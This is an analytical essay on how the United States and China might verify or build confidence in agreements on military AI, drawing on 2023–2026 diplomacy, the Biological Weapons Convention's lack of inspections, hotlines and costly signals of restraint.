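The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsers agree to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

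The declaration's rules cover how a military manages its AI, and they don't limit what it can build or how much. The declaration calls for documentation that a country's own defense personnel can audit, but gives foreign governments no right to see it. Most endorsers are American allies and partners, which have little reason to fear that the others will cheat. The February text also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text left this out.

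President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to both governments' accounts. The statement was not a treaty and had no provisions for checking compliance. The United States had already adopted the principle as its own policy, and a Chinese leader would have little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so both sides could keep the promise while giving up almost nothing.

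The statement covers only the final decision. Either country could still let AI interpret early-warning data or draw up the options a leader sees, and these uses might greatly influence the decision. The statement was useful mainly because China had previously said little in public about the matter, and both governments had now endorsed the same sentence.

### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

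Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry used "AI" in otherwise similar wording. Neither arrangement limits any weapon, training run or use of AI, and neither includes verification.

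Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had also not said which incidents would lead them to use the channel or what each would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government-funded broadcaster, that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country would be a likely trigger. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

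Some people on the Chinese side want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the channel could not remain a verbal promise. The version Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* called for agreement on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. Acting on a failure to report would require a way to detect incidents that a government had concealed.

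A channel also has to carry messages that the other side can believe. Suppose Washington finds a Chinese AI agent inside a power company's network and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Beijing calls to say it was an accident. If Beijing would say so in either case, the call tells Washington nothing, and the 30 percent stands. Now suppose that Beijing also hands over records of what the agent did, and that such records would look convincing after nine accidents in ten but after only one deliberate attack in ten. The chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

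(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

(These numbers are invented.) The records might also reveal how the agent works, so even a hotline can involve a trade-off between reassurance and secrecy. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counts as the first dialogue a September session held during trade talks in the United States. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that both sides had confirmed the next one for November 27. Public reports don't establish whether it took place by the end of November.

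### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act on its own in "major military actions." VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Chinese accounts are more general than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports similar language from the Chinese embassy in Washington. Neither Chinese account mentions military decisions. Beijing may have agreed to what Bessent described and chosen not to publish it,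 or Bessent may have given a broad remark a more specific meaning.

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a single target, but later in the interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. Under that rule, a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of strikes to software. The American government has not explained whether approving the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack, a question Volný raises in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on a Czech news portal.

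*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Even if the two countries agreed on a definition of human control, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a person had really made a decision.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 statement but is weaker, because governments have more to gain from automating ordinary combat than a nuclear launch. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An army could gradually break the understanding without anyone in Washington or Beijing deciding to cheat.

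### The ban on germ weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not require routine declarations or inspections to check that states comply. A party that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States could accept the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His officials had concluded that the weapons were slow and unpredictable in battle and that American nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. He also had reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass killing. Inspections would have been difficult in any case, because a laboratory needs much the same equipment to make vaccines as to make weapons,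 and the Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors. A British draft of 1969 proposed UN investigations of complaints that a state had used biological weapons, but even that was only partly adopted.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their biological weapons program. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organization that did secret weapons research alongside legitimate medical work. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked with diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

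In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a violation and asked the Soviet Union for an explanation the following year, but it had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, nearly 20 years after the Soviet Union had signed the ban on biological weapons.

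Inspections might have revealed the Soviet biological weapons program earlier. When American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts restricted access and avoided questions, but the visitors still left convinced that the Soviet Union was developing such weapons. But they had Pasechnik's information to guide them, which inspectors in the 1970s would not have had.

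The lack of verification also left Soviet leaders unsure whether the United States had given up its biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation was a fraud. Inspections in the United States might have weakened that belief, although leaders who wanted the weapons for other reasons could have ignored the evidence.

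The violation was dangerous for the United States but probably not ruinous, since the country could still retaliate with nuclear weapons and would not have rebuilt its own biological arsenal to match. Signing therefore left it little worse off than having no treaty would have. Many other countries kept to the ban, and the treaty gave Yeltsin's government an existing obligation that it could promise to fulfill. But a government that believes a secret AI lead could be decisive can't count on recovering from a similar deception.

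### What intelligence and quick responses can replace

Intelligence can replace inspections where violations are visible from outside, as with missile silos. At Sverdlovsk, it produced well-founded suspicion but not proof. With AI, intelligence is more likely to expose a very large data center than a change in a drone's software.

Talks can add to that intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that discussing AI safety gives Washington insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for holding the talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal little in them. An American account of a laboratory accident could be just as useful to China.

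A state that can respond quickly has more time to detect cheating, but it still has to detect it. Defenses that are always in place work without detection. If a government secures its power grid against unknown software flaws, a rival's secret hacking model does less damage even if no one knows it exists.

In the formula, such defenses improve the payoff of being cheated. If they raise it from −20 to −4, the level of suspicion a government can tolerate without any monitoring rises from 7 to 23 percent. They would also reduce what the rival gains by cheating. Such defenses work better for protecting hospitals and power stations than in battle, where there may be no good defense against an enemy who reacts faster.

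### What confidence-building measures can replace

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, which the United States used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. The United States and China hold regular talks for a similar purpose, and their naval officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 (Arab News, *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026).

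Confidence-building measures can partly replace verification when the danger is an accident, because both sides then want the truth known. They don't deter a state that has decided to cheat. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories every year, and the Soviet Union took part without disclosing its weapons program.

States can also drop such measures easily. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks argues that departures from expected behavior can at least serve as an early warning. If China reported AI incidents every few months and then stopped, American analysts would have reason to look more closely, although the silence might only mean nothing had gone wrong.

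### Showing restraint

A state can also try to prove its intentions by making sacrifices. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it were about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI, could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use that advantage to destroy them as independent countries. Rivals who feared this might attack first. Patell and Guest don't assume that such an advantage is technically possible, since a rival might act on the fear alone.

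Private assurances are what game theorists call cheap talk, because a government with bad intentions can give them as easily as one with good intentions. A costly signal is meant to distinguish the two. The simplest kind is a sunk cost, which a state pays immediately and never recovers, but Patell and Guest find that it doesn't distinguish them in this case. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 50 to the United States whatever its plans, and that dominating its rivals later would be worth another 100 to an aggressive United States but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 50 to reassure its rivals, but the aggressive one would pay up to 150, so it would match any payment the restrained one was willing to make. Costs that a state commits to pay later, however it behaves, fail for the same reason.

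A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise is more useful. The usual example is the damage to a government's reputation when it breaks a public pledge. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world might not care what other countries thought of it.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the United States placing assets in escrow and getting them back only if it kept its promise. The aggressive government in the example, which would gain 100 units by breaking the promise, would still break it with 60 at stake but not with 120. The restrained government would eventually recover the whole deposit.

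The stakes would grow with American power. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a state that could overpower everyone else could presumably seize the deposit. Intentions can also change, because power itself might alter what leaders want, or a new president might want to use an advantage that the previous one had sincerely promised not to use.

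Rivals don't need complete reassurance, however. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 units if the United States destroyed it and 100 by attacking first, and that attacking would remove the danger. The rival has no reason to attack if it puts the chance of destruction below 10 percent. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it must put the chance of the United States using that advantage to destroy it below 10 percent to hold off. But if it sees only a 60 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it, it can tolerate a chance of aggressive use of up to 33 percent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.10). This is why Patell and Guest think several imperfect measures together might be enough.

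The strongest measure would be to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. Rivals would then have to confirm that the known systems do refuse, that nobody has altered them since, and that no secret systems exist, so most of the verification problem would remain. A weaker version would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents in which developers define how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think this would send a useful signal even if Americans could get around it.

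Costly signals can therefore replace some evidence about a state's intentions, but they reveal little about what it has secretly built. They suit a promise not to attack better than a limit on training, because the victim of an attack would know the promise had been broken.

### Whether modest steps lead anywhere

Supporters of the US–China dialogue expect small agreements to make larger ones easier to reach. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation. Patell and Guest see diplomacy as a way to build relationships and channels that governments can use to negotiate stronger commitments.

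The best precedent is probably a 1986 agreement in Stockholm on military exercises in Europe. It was a confidence-building measure that did not reduce any forces, but it let states inspect each other's military activities, and the inspected state could not refuse. Soviet leaders accepted this over their top general's objections. American officers carried out an inspection in the Soviet Union in 1987, a few months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which had a much more intrusive inspection system. Gorbachev wanted better relations anyway, so the Stockholm agreement may have reflected the change in Soviet policy more than it caused the treaty.

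Skeptics think the two countries may go no further than the present steps. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Chan called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Leaders can also present a vague understanding as a success, which reduces the pressure to do more. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

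The biological weapons convention supports the skeptics, since its members have exchanged information since 1986 and later talks on inspections still failed. On AI, the leaders' promises grew from covering nuclear weapons in 2024 to covering military decisions in general in 2026, but the later promise is less precise and doesn't appear in a joint text. Still, it's hard to argue that these promises replaced a verified limit, because neither government had offered one.

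The details of the next steps may matter more than how ambitious they sound. If Washington and Beijing required their companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo suggests, they would build up records and trained staff that a later monitoring system could use. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Unlike another general statement about human control, common tests would give inspectors something to check if the two governments ever agreed on a limit.
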